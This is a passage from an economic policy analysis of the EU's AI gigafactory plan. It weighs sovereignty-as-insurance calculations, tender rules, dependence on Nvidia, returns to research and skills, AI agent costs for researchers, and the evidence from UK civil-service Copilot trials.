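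The case for early building is strongest for developers who need a very large cluster for themselves, and rents for such clusters were still rising in November. But the models they train lose value quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* treats a finished model as an asset whose characteristics never change, so any fall in its value is obsolescence, which it finds is caused by rivals' new releases. A European developer that gets its chips a year late may launch a model that is already outdated, and one that gets them on time will still need to train a successor soon. Public support for such a developer would have to continue well beyond the first €1 billion.

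## Sovereignty as insurance: a benefit that ordinary returns leave out

A gigafactory could cost more than rented computing and still be worth having if it kept running when foreign suppliers stopped serving Europe. This benefit is part of what politicians call sovereignty, the ability to keep using and controlling a technology when foreign suppliers or governments object. Europe relies on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs' proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*.

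"Sovereignty" has no settled meaning. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*, Virkkunen defines technological sovereignty as Europe making its own choices without depending on single dominant suppliers, "especially from non-like-minded countries". Sarkar (2026), in *Searching for European Alternatives*, notes that researchers have proposed many definitions and that this ambiguity lets different groups use the word for their own ends.

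### What the tender requires, encourages and waives

A data centre can be European in its location, in the law that controls it, in the people who operate it, and in its chips and software. A Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands is European in location only. S3NS, a cloud company controlled by the French group Thales, is European in location, law and operation, but it runs Google's software.

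EuroHPC JU treats the four meanings of sovereignty very differently in the gigafactory tender, and it waives many of its conditions for anchor customers, including American hyperscalers.

| Meaning | Required | Encouraged | Waived for anchor customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Site in an EU member state; operating data stays in the EU | – | Data from the customer's own services need not stay in the EU |
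| Legal control | Lead company controlled by Europeans; host company established in the EU | – | The customer's services may fall outside EU-only jurisdiction |
| Operation | Staff of the lead or host company run the core systems from inside the EU | – | The customer runs its own share |
| Technology | A credible plan for bringing in European software | European software running by year four; European chips in phase two | The customer can use its own software |

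The ownership test is strict for the lead company. EuroHPC traces its ownership up to the final owners and also counts vetoes and commercial or financial links that give decisive influence. The host company only has to be established in the EU, and other consortium members can come from any OECD country, including the United States. But bidders must also show that foreign laws can't reach the site's data. A host with an American parent would find this hard, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

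Bids earn few points for European technology. The criterion covering strategic autonomy and European software and chips counts for 12 per cent of the quality score, although some other criteria also take sovereignty into account. Supply-chain security counts for about 3 per cent, roughly half as much as the speed tests. European software is due by the fourth year after the first chips start running, and public payments stop after the fifth. Public buyers could therefore pay for four years of computing on foreign software and one on European software.

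The waiver for anchor customers matters most to their own customers. If an American cloud company rented a third of a gigafactory, it could sell its usual services from there. A French hospital that bought those services might have little more protection than in any of the company's other data centres. EuroHPC still requires the operator to screen all end users and prevent leaks from the underlying machines across the whole site.

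In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, asked for the exclusion of any consortium dominated by a non-European hyperscaler and for public approval of every allocation of computing to a non-European customer. EuroHPC partly met the ownership demand, but it opened the sites to users worldwide and requires approval only for contracts that might raise strategic or security concerns.

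### The insurance calculation

The yearly value of a gigafactory as insurance is

value = chance of losing access in a year × loss if that happens × share of the loss that the sites would prevent

The sites pay off as insurance if the value of that insurance exceeds their extra cost, which is public spending on them minus the value of their computing in ordinary times.

Suppose a cut-off has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost the EU €90 billion, about 0.5 per cent of its yearly output. If seven finished sites prevented a tenth of the loss, the insurance would be worth €90 million a year. In the earlier example, public buyers pay €10 billion for hours worth €7 billion to their users, an extra cost of €3 billion, or €600 million a year over five years. On these assumptions, the insurance costs nearly seven times what it is worth.

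All these inputs are guesses, so the table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they are.

| Input | Low guess | Value per year | High guess | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing access | 0.1% | €9 million | 5% | €450 million |
| Loss | €20 billion | €20 million | €200 billion | €200 million |
| Share of the loss prevented | 1% | €9 million | 30% | €270 million |

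The yearly chance of a cut-off has the widest range of the inputs, because Europe has never had a general cut-off from which to estimate it. With the other inputs unchanged, the sites break even if the chance is 6.7 per cent a year, or about one cut-off every 15 years. Someone who thinks the chance is 5 per cent and that the sites would prevent 30 per cent of the loss would estimate the benefit at €1.35 billion a year, more than twice the extra cost.

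The extra cost matters as much as the chance. If users got €9.5 billion of value from the hours, the extra cost would fall to €100 million a year, and a chance of 1.1 per cent would be enough to justify it. The insurance therefore costs less when the gigafactory is busy than when it is half-empty.

People buy fire insurance even though it costs more than their average loss, because money is worth more to them after a fire. This effect is small when a loss is spread over a whole economy. If a euro's value is inversely proportional to income, as is commonly assumed, a euro is worth only 0.5 per cent more in an economy that has lost 0.5 per cent of its income, but twice as much to a company that has lost half of its income. The calculation should therefore give extra weight to losses that fall on a few companies or hospitals.

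Sovereignty can also make a cut-off less likely, because a foreign government gains less by threatening a country that has an alternative. If the sites lowered the chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, that alone would be worth €180 million a year, twice the value in the first example. But this only works if that government can't also withhold the chips.

Some buyers want independence for its own sake, which the calculation leaves out. Sarkar found that European public bodies that gave up dominant software products mostly cited cost or the difficulty of changing supplier before 2020, and increasingly cited sovereignty after that. Copenhagen and Aarhus mentioned uncertainty about the American administration. Sarkar also found that online commenters who favoured European software were willing to accept products that did less. Both groups were already interested in switching, so these findings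 don't show how much most Europeans would pay.

### Three ways to lose access

If the US government ordered American cloud companies to stop serving European customers, a European-run gigafactory would keep working and its users would keep their data. But much of what stopped elsewhere would be email, databases and payment systems, which need ordinary servers and would take months to move. The sites are also small for this purpose. Public buyers would control perhaps a quarter to a third of the hours, or 150,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents at full size. Nscale's project for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal will grow to more than 66,000 newer Nvidia chips, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI boom could undermine its own chip strategy*. Each does the work of about two and a half H100s, so this one project would match the public share of all seven gigafactories.

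In such a crisis, the chips rented by an American anchor customer would still be in the building, and the consortium could offer them to others once it had settled the contract. Public buyers would benefit more from a clause giving them priority access to the whole site in an emergency. The tender specifications offer them large blocks of chips for very heavy jobs, but only on a best-efforts basis.

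A halt in chip sales would take effect more slowly, since chips already in Europe would keep running. If sales and spare parts stopped for two years and 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, a site with 100,000 chips would still have about 90,000. But if the halt came between the two phases, a large site could not grow beyond around 40,000. An end to support could do more harm than an end to sales, because operators need software updates to fix security holes.

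In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of AI chips to about 120 countries, including 17 EU members, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The restricted countries included Greece and Portugal, which now back bids for large gigafactories, but not Germany, Italy or Spain. The rule would have split the Nordic-Baltic consortium by limiting sales to Estonia and Latvia but not to Finland and Sweden. A restriction by an ally is therefore quite plausible, though this one would have limited sales rather than ended them, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

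Owning a data centre doesn't help if a developer keeps its best model to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. A European bank that wasn't on the list could not have run the model on a gigafactory, because Anthropic kept the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Europe could only have trained a rival, and doing so at the scale of 2026's leading models would keep a finished large gigafactory busy for almost a year. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public after about two months, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The sites would prevent almost none of the loss from this kind of restriction, so their insurance value against it is close to zero, however likely such restrictions become.

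Expertise and good relations helped more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was able to test Mythos Preview that same month.

### Cheaper insurance

| | Cut-off of US cloud services | Halt in chip sales | Restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European-run gigafactory | Protects its own users | Helps until the chips wear out | No help |
| Reserved capacity with several European suppliers | Protects those with a reservation | Helps until the chips wear out | No help |
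| Portable software | Shortens the move to another supplier | Helps if another chip maker can still sell | No help |
| Open-weight models | Keep a model available, if there are chips to run it | No direct help | Replace part of what is missing |
| Agreements with allies | Help while governments honour them | Help while governments honour them | Help if they include access to models |

A government can pay a supplier to make chips available in an emergency without renting them all year. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, about €2.42, renting 50,000 H100s for a year costs €1.06 billion. If suppliers accepted a fee of 10 per cent of that, the reserve would cost €106 million a year. To match the public share of seven finished gigafactories, a government would need to reserve about 150,000 chips. The fee would have to be below 19 per cent for this to cost less than €600 million a year. In a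 shortage like that of mid-2026, suppliers would probably want a higher fee, because they would have to cut off other customers to supply the government.

The European Commission already spreads its own cloud contracts across suppliers. In April 2026 it awarded up to €180 million over six years to four providers or groups of providers, according to Underside's *European Commission* (2026). If each of four suppliers had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in any year, all four would fail together about once in 160,000 years, but this would rise to about once a century if a single event with a yearly chance of 1 per cent could stop them all. The protection therefore depends on what the suppliers share. S3NS is part of one of the four groups, and the others may well use Nvidia chips for AI.

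Portable software makes alternative chips more useful, because code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, has to be adapted to run on them. If other chips were available and portable code cut the time needed to switch from twelve months to three, it would prevent about three quarters of a loss that grows steadily with time. *Open standards for Europe's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an open letter to the Commission, argues that open standards would let European suppliers join the sites later. It also warns that portable software isn't enough if one foreign company supplies most of the critical components, and asks the Commission to check how concentrated each bidder's supply chain is.

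Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. The developer can stop publishing new versions, but it can't take back a copy that a hospital already has. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. If access to a leading model is restricted, they limit the loss to roughly that gap, though a few months can matter a great deal for cyber defence. Some governments won't want to use Chinese models for sensitive work, even on their own machines. Europe also needs chips to run open-weight models, but a ministry needs far fewer to run a model than a developer needs to train one.

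Agreements with allies cost little money and are the only option in the table that could open a restricted model directly. They are also the easiest to break. An EU government that had relied on friendship with Washington would have been on the January 2025 list. The agreements would be more reliable if Europe had something to withhold, but the sites would give it little to withhold because they depend on American chips.

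These options work best together. A moderate reserve of chips under European control, with portable software and downloaded models, would cover most of the cloud case and part of the model case. The strongest argument for the gigafactories is that somebody has to own the reserved chips, and private suppliers may not keep enough of them in Europe under European control. This supports a public reserve, but not necessarily seven sites of 75,000 chips or more.

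### Does the plan deepen reliance on Nvidia?

Eighteen members of the European Parliament warned the Commission about depending on a single chip supplier and questioned how the gigafactories would reduce Europe's strategic dependencies, Techzine reported in 2026. Internet Policy Review published a similar warning that Europe could end up subsidising the companies it wants to depend on less.

The objection is strongest on software. CEPS (2025) argues that Europeans might not fully control how a site operates if developers build their models with Nvidia's CUDA software. Every project written for CUDA makes switching to other chips later more expensive, and public money would pay for many such projects. EuroHPC accepts chips from any maker, but its speed tests give the most points to the fastest machines, which probably favours Nvidia.

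Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the gigafactory plan was about "sovereign compute" and that European industry needed data "fully protected under European law". According to Techzine, he declined to address the concern about Nvidia directly. His answer covers legal control, but the members of parliament had asked about technology.

The Commission gave a fuller answer in March 2026, when Virkkunen (2026) responded to a question about reliance on other countries by pointing to the planned Cloud and AI Development Act (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*). The Act would define sovereign cloud services for public buyers and aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2030. Unless other chip makers gain ground, that would also mean buying many more Nvidia chips.

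The Commission's letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm reduce the risk from any one company failing or raising its prices. They don't reduce the risk from American export controls, since all three companies are American. According to an OECD paper, the planned revision of the EU Chips Act is meant to reduce dependence on foreign chips, including those for gigafactories. But new chip factories take years to build, and consortia will order their first chips soon after the awards in 2027.

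Europe would depend on Nvidia even if it built its own AI data centres. Mistral has ordered 13,800 Nvidia chips for its data centre near Paris, and Deutsche Telekom is using nearly 10,000 in Munich, Tech Policy Press reports. But relying on Nvidia for chips is less dangerous than relying on an American company for cloud services, because a cloud company can close an account overnight, while a chip that a European operator owns keeps working for years. A gigafactory that replaced rented American cloud services with Nvidia chips under European control would leave Europe better protected, though still dependent on Nvidia.

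France has called for the gigafactories to test and scale up European technology instead of mainly adding to demand for Nvidia's hardware, according to Digital Watch's *France pushes EU AI gigafactories to support European technology*. The tender permits this but does not require it, and a consortium with loans to repay has little reason to install unproven chips. EuroHPC could carry the risk by reserving a small part of its own computing hours for them. A reserve equal to 5 per cent of a large site's minimum size would be 5,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a serious trial but too few to make the site fail if the chips performed poorly.

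## Research and skills: returns, delays and dependence on compute

Most of the EU's money for the first phase of the gigafactories comes out of Horizon Europe, so research is the main thing Europe gives up. Economists can use decades of data to estimate the returns on public research, but they can't yet do this for public AI compute.

### What an extra euro of research returns

The returns to public research are hard to measure because governments often raise research budgets for reasons that also affect the economy, such as a boom or a war, and because the benefits take years to appear. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined every major change since the Second World War in the research money that the US Congress gave five agencies, including NASA and the National Institutes of Health. They selected the changes that had no obvious link to the state of the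 economy and tracked productivity for 15 years after each one.

When extra civilian research money raised the government's research capital (the value of its past research, after depreciation) by 1 per cent, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent. The effect became clear only after eight to 15 years. Military research had no detectable effect in that time, perhaps because secrecy limits who can use the results.

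Some of the 0.2 per cent came from schools, universities and roads that state and local governments built in the same years. Fieldhouse and Mertens remove that part and find that 1 per cent more civilian research capital raises productivity by about 0.06 per cent. Civilian research capital has averaged 3.9 per cent of US GDP, so one more dollar of it adds roughly 0.06 / 0.039, or $1.54, to output each year. Their own estimates, from several methods, range from $1.40 to $2.10, a return of 140 to 210 per cent a year. They estimate a considerably lower return on public infrastructure.

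The delay is counted from the vote in Congress. Agencies' spending hardly changes for the first six quarters after that and peaks after about six years. Productivity then moves roughly in step with research capital. A European programme that paid out its grants within two years might therefore produce results sooner.

Even a long delay costs less than one might expect. If r is the extra output per year from one euro of research, d the share of its value that research loses each year, i the interest rate and L the delay in years, the benefit is worth today

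value = r / (i + d) × 1 / (1 + i)^L

At 3 per cent interest, a ten-year delay reduces the value of research returns by about a quarter. The table shows what one euro of research is worth after such a delay. It uses the low American estimate and a return one third as large, with two depreciation rates from the range that US statisticians use for business research.

| Return on research | Research loses 20 per cent of its value a year | Research loses 40 per cent of its value a year |
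|---|---|---|
| 140 per cent a year | €4.53 | €2.42 |
| 47 per cent a year | €1.51 | €0.81 |

A euro spent on European AI research could thus return a third as much as one spent on American research and still be worth more than the €1.20 that a euro of new taxes costs in the earlier example. It would be worth less than that if the findings also became outdated very quickly, which is a real possibility in AI.

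Other work supports a high return on public research. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy explains that the evidence used to be hard to apply because general estimates mix public and private research, and studies of single programmes may not be representative. He discusses Fieldhouse and Mertens alongside a 2024 paper by Dyèvre, who used company accounts and patents instead of budget votes and also found large gains. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* estimates that the research increases authorised in the US CHIPS and Science Act would raise American productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent after seven years or more, if Congress funded them.

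The case for applying these numbers to Europe is weaker. They are averages for the whole postwar period, and the next grant may do less than the average one. Much of the variation comes from NASA during the space race, and without NASA the estimated gain is about the same size but far less certain. The estimates also count only gains to American business, while European AI researchers publish results that companies in California can use immediately.

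They are even weaker evidence about compute. American statisticians record most spending on major research facilities and equipment as infrastructure, so the 140 per cent is mainly a return on researchers and what they use day to day. Spending on such facilities has averaged only about 5 per cent of other government research spending in the United States. The return on a supercomputer might be higher or lower than 140 per cent.

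The computing hours that the EU buys for scientists won't bring returns any faster than grants. A biologist who trains a model at an AI gigafactory in 2029 still has to test the results, and a company then has to make something from them. Compute can bring a quicker return only when the hours go to companies or public offices that already have a use for them.

### RAISE and the "CERN for AI"

RAISE, the EU's virtual institute for AI in science, is meant to join the two kinds of spending. Under the European Commission's science strategy, it would support both research on AI itself and the use of AI in other sciences. RAISE would consist of networks of laboratories with shared access to funding, data and EU computing. Most networks would focus on one discipline, such as materials science, and another would link laboratories working on the most advanced AI.

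The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) has started slowly. Its first grant, worth €3 million, pays for coordination (EUbusiness, *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*). In June 2026 the institute was still in its pilot phase, and the Commission was seeking scientists for the institute's advisory board, with applications due by 4 September (era.gv.at, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). Science|Business reported worries about the plan's scale, speed and flexibility from the week of its launch.

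Most of the money around RAISE is for compute. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* lists €600 million for time on gigafactories, eight times the €75 million for networks and doctoral training. But Horizon Europe pays for researchers mainly through its ordinary grants, and its 2025 work programme alone contained more than €1.6 billion for AI. If the €600 million pays for five years of computing, that is €120 million a year, or at most 7.5 per cent of the 2025 AI funding. It would be about 4 per cent if the Commission reached its target of €3 billion a year.

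The €600 million can therefore look like far too much compute compared with RAISE, or rather little compared with all of the EU's AI research. The second comparison is fairer, because researchers on ordinary grants could use the hours too. But it leaves out that the money came from other fields, whose researchers may never want time on a gigafactory.

Some proposals would go much further and build a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share the cost of machines that none would build alone. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, argues that the EU's current initiatives fall far short of this and that Europe needs a single research centre. The best-known plan is *CERN for AI*, by the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its proposed centre would work mainly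 on trustworthy AI, pursue several lines of research at once, and spend €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive compute. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) followed with a blueprint for the institution.

That budget is €10–12 billion a year, or 75 to 87 per cent of Horizon Europe's average annual spending on all research. Nearly all of it would go on machines. Employing 1,000 researchers at €152,000 each, the senior staff cost used earlier, would take about 1.5 per cent of the budget, and employing them at €500,000 each would take 4 or 5 per cent. The centre could therefore afford to match private salaries, which universities can't.

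The plan makes sense if Europe wants to train models that compete with the leading ones, since that takes compute on a scale no university grant can cover. For other research, it would cost a great deal for the 1,000 people it would employ. The Centre for Future Generations has also suggested a smaller start. Its *RAISE the bar* argues that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of the larger institution, which would let governments fund staff first and decide on the compute later.

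### Training workers

"Skills" covers the few people who build AI systems, the many who will use them at work, and pupils who won't start work for years. The best recent European evidence concerns firms that use AI. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, studied more than 12,000 firms outside finance between 2019 and 2024. They combined the investment bank's yearly survey of managers with company accounts.

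In the raw data, labour productivity is roughly a fifth higher at firms that use AI. Most of that gap has little to do with AI, because adopters are also larger, more innovative and better financed. To separate the effect of AI, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each EU firm with American firms of the same sector and size, with similar levels of innovation, investment, management and outside finance. They then used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to predict whether the EU firm would. A European firm can't change what its American peers do, so the predicted part of its AI use shouldn't reflect how well the firm is doing.

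By this method, AI raises labour productivity by 4 per cent, firms that adopt it don't cut jobs, and their workers earn more. These estimates could be wrong if another improvement, such as better industrial software, spread through the same sectors on both continents and raised productivity by itself.

Experiments with single tasks find much larger gains, of 14 to 40 per cent in writing and customer service. Most jobs include many tasks that AI doesn't affect, and the survey counts a firm as an adopter if it uses AI or big data analytics in any part of the business. The survey also ended before AI agents could work alone for hours, so a firm that adopts AI in 2026 may well gain more.

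Aldasoro and colleagues find bigger gains where firms also invest in software and data or in training their staff, which fits the earlier argument about complements. They conclude that policy must go beyond subsidies for hardware. But firms that invest in training may also be better managed in ways a survey doesn't capture, so management may account for some of the extra gain.

As a rough calculation, suppose a worker produces €60,000 of value a year, so a 4 per cent gain is worth €2,400. A week's training costs about €2,100, as in the earlier comparison of uses. If the firm would get none of that gain without training, the week pays for itself in under a year. If training adds only a quarter of the gain, it takes three and a half years, and by then the worker will probably be using different tools.

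One reason firms may need public money for training with such high returns is that a trained worker can leave for a competitor, so the firm pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. This applies much more to general skills, such as checking an AI system's output, than to skills in using a firm's own software. Public money for courses in a particular company's product would mostly replace what the firm or the supplier would have spent anyway.

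Among firms with 10 to 49 employees, 24 per cent use AI, compared with 45 per cent of those with more than 250, and the productivity gains are concentrated in medium and large firms. A lack of data and trained staff may be holding small firms back, and public programmes could help with that. AI may also be less useful to a firm with 15 employees, in which case a subsidy would increase adoption without raising productivity much.

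On average, EU firms adopted AI at about the same rate as American ones over these years, although national rates ranged from 22 per cent in Romania to 52 per cent in Sweden. The gap was largest in countries with less developed financial markets, where adoption jumped in 2022 and then stalled. More compute wouldn't obviously help there, since a firm in Romania can rent the same cloud services as one in Sweden.

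### Teaching AI in schools

School education takes longest to show results. A 12-year-old in 2026 will start work in the 2030s, after several more generations of AI, so lessons in how to use today's products will be of little use. Mathematics, statistics and careful reading should stay useful for longer. Research on earlier technologies, which Aldasoro and colleagues cite, links how quickly countries adopt new technology to how educated their people are, which supports good schools in general more than classes in AI.

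Schools are a national responsibility, so the EU can do little for them beyond planning and coordination. The Commission's science strategy refers to a digital education plan, an AI skills academy and a roadmap for 2030. Only the governments that have to match the EU's contribution to a gigafactory face a choice between spending on schools and spending on compute.

### Specialists, and what keeps them in Europe

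Specialists take four years or more to train. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 will finish around 2031. By then, the first gigafactory chips will be about three years old if they arrive on time. Governments that want specialists to use those machines from the start have to attract or keep people who are already trained.

The counts that put the United States far ahead of Europe in top AI researchers are based on where people work. They don't distinguish a German who moved to California from a Californian who never left, so they can't show how many specialists Europe trained and then lost. A government deciding whether to spend on training or retention would need to follow its own graduates for several years.

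Pay is one reason researchers leave universities, though they do not always leave Europe. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough estimates of pay, from around $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for the most sought-after people in private laboratories. The figures are mostly American, and very few people earn anything close to the top one. Even so, no European university can close the gap by raising salaries slightly.

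Compute is part of the reason for the gap. A researcher who makes a $1 billion computing budget 1 per cent more productive is worth $10 million a year to the company. The same person with a small cluster at a university would add far less. Specialists who left a European university for one of the new gigafactories would at least stay in Europe.

Training also costs more per specialist if graduates leave Europe. A four-year doctoral place at €82,000 a year costs €328,000. If 40 per cent of graduates emigrate, the cost for each specialist who stays is about €547,000. Those who leave may still benefit Europe by publishing, returning or founding companies with European partners.

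Retention bonuses also go to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose 60 of 100 graduates would stay without a bonus, and an extra €20,000 a year for five years persuades another 15. The government pays all 75, which costs €7.5 million, or €500,000 for each additional specialist. On these invented numbers, keeping one more specialist costs about as much as training one more who stays. The cost would fall quickly if the bonus persuaded more people, or if a government could offer it only to those with a job offer abroad.

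The Commission relies mostly on working conditions to attract researchers. In its strategy, it promises the RAISE networks funding that lasts long enough to plan research, along with data and compute, and refers to separate schemes to ease visas and improve research careers. It also wants to support research engineers and data stewards, who keep experiments and datasets in order and often have no clear career path at a university. These staff cost little compared with star researchers, and a shortage of them can leave expensive machines idle.

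Some obstacles to using AI in science could be removed with little money. In a Wiley survey that the Commission cites, 81 per cent of researchers had concerns about AI models, such as accuracy or privacy, and 63 per cent pointed to a lack of guidelines. Doctoral networks and gigafactories would do little to address these problems.

### Computing as a running cost of research

Research and compute compete for money in the EU budget, but they complement each other in the laboratory. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, earned its creators the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry. It needed both Google DeepMind's computing power and high-quality experimental data from the publicly funded European Molecular Biology Laboratory.

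AI agents are making computing a daily cost of research, like chemicals in a chemistry laboratory. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This figure is based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are probably well above its own costs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

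Without help, the agents finished 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. Some of the improvement came from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

No European university group could spend this much. On the assumptions used earlier, salaries and related costs for one senior and three junior researchers come to about €400,000 a year. At October's exchange rate, $2,400 is about €2,120. The table is based on 220 working days a year.

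| Share of OpenAI's median use | Per researcher per day | Team of four per year | Computing as a share of the team's total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | €21 | €19,000 | 4 per cent |
| 5 per cent | €106 | €93,000 | 19 per cent |
| 10 per cent | €212 | €187,000 | 32 per cent |
| 25 per cent | €530 | €466,000 | 54 per cent |
| 100 per cent | €2,120 | €1.87 million | 82 per cent |

With a fixed budget, a group that used agents at a tenth of OpenAI's level could employ 2.7 people instead of four. It would get more done overall only if each person's output rose by at least 47 per cent. At OpenAI's full level, each person would have to do 5.7 times as much.

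OpenAI also asked 101 people how many colleagues they would give up for access to the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of the team. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, each does 67 per cent more, which would easily justify the 10 per cent level but fall far short of justifying the full one. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells agents. Their work is also largely coding, which agents do best, so a historian or a field biologist would gain less.

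European groups should probably spend a smaller share of their money on agents than OpenAI does, because European researchers cost less. An hour saved is worth more when the researcher earns several times as much. By the same logic, the right share will rise as agents improve or get cheaper. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson, gives the recent pace in its title. If that pace had held throughout, a European group spending a tenth of what OpenAI's researchers spent in October would have matched their spending in about July. A computing budget fixed in a five-year grant would soon be far too large or far too small.

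Agents may also change which specialists are worth training. They already do much of the work that junior researchers used to learn from. OpenAI's interviewees complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent had helped to find key insights for the model's successor. One had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Training a doctoral student until 2031 assumes that it will, at least in part.

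The need to check AI output is the best reason to expect that extra compute might make skilled people more valuable. In October OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised 14 others. More agents will produce more output, and people will have to check it until machines can do so reliably.

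At the 10 per cent level, the EU's €600 million, or €120 million a year, would pay for agents for about 2,600 researchers. But the money buys time on gigafactory chips, and researchers can't run the strongest agents there because American companies don't release the underlying models. Scientists could use the hours to run open-weight agents or train their own models, which suits a climate scientist better than a team that mainly needs help with code. A group that would rather rent a leading agent or hire a data engineer can't exchange its hours for either.

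Horizon Europe could find out what researchers want by awarding a few hundred grants that holders may spend on salaries, gigafactory hours or commercial AI services, and publishing what they choose. If most chose gigafactory hours at the price the EU pays, that would be good evidence that the Commission had bought the right thing, and if they chose salaries, the Commission would know before the second phase.

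## Public-sector AI and standards bodies: where money is not always the limit

Extra money for AI helps an organisation only up to its absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend well in a given time, which can be small. Suppose an agency with 100 staff can recruit and train a fifth more people each year. It would have 20 extra people in the first year and 44 in the second, or 64 extra person-years in total. At €152,000 a year each, the senior staff cost used earlier, they would cost €9.7 million. If a government gave the agency €100 million for those two years, about nine tenths would go to consultants or remain unspent.

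The EU offers €100 million to one medium gigafactory for its first phase, so a fair way to compare other uses is to ask what an extra €100 million would change within two years. Compute can easily use that much, because a chip maker will accept an order of that size in a single contract. But the money is paid out slowly, because the EU starts paying only once the chips are running. By early 2029 a medium site might have received about €10 million.

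### What it costs to use AI in a public office

If a benefits office wants an AI system to read incoming letters and prepare case files, the fee for the AI model is the most visible cost but often one of the smaller ones.

| Cost | What it pays for | What extra money can do within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Cleaning records and joining them up; legal checks on sharing them | Speeds up the cleaning, but not a change in the law |
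| Procurement | Writing the tender, comparing bids, checking security | Pays for more buyers, but bidders still need time to respond |
| Integration | Connecting the system to the software that handles cases | Helps until the few engineers who know the old software are fully booked |
| Staff time | Training, checking the output, redesigning the work | Pays for replacements while staff learn |
| Usage fees | Licences, or a charge for each use | Takes effect almost at once |

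If the tender takes nine months and integration another twelve, the office can use the system for three months before the two years are over. Money can shorten both stages somewhat. A government that wants quick results will be tempted to buy licences for a ready-made assistant, which needs little integration. Most of the evidence from public offices concerns these assistants.

### What the trials found

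The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial that gave 20,000 British government employees in twelve organisations Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, from the end of September to the end of December 2024. Near the end, 7,115 users estimated how much time they saved each day by choosing from a list of ranges. Taking the middle of each range, and 60 minutes for the highest answer, gave an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Seventeen per cent noticed no clear saving.

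People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and those who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would fall to about nine minutes. The trial also had no comparison group.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on that. The department surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it, and adjusted for grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so users may have differed from non-users in ways the survey missed, and nobody measured their work before the trial. Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public, took no part.

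A third evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), is the one sceptics will find most useful. About 70 per cent of the 1,000 licences went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. In November 2024, 300 of the users kept a diary for a week of every task they did with Copilot and estimated how long each would have taken without it. The department then corrected the savings by counting time as lost when someone hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was there.

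| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | Hours saved after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correction can undervalue new tasks, since a summary that nobody would have written before may still be worth reading. But it shows how much of a reported saving can come from work that would not otherwise have been done.

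The department also watched eleven people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. With so few people, one skilled analyst could have reversed a result, but a larger experiment in financial regulation had similar results. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), staff with generative AI answered questions about documents 34 per cent faster than a control group, and their answers were 17 per cent better. On a data task they were no faster and their answers were 12 per cent worse.

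The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the saved time raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement. This doesn't show that productivity stayed the same, because productivity wasn't a key aim of the evaluation and the department collected little data on it.

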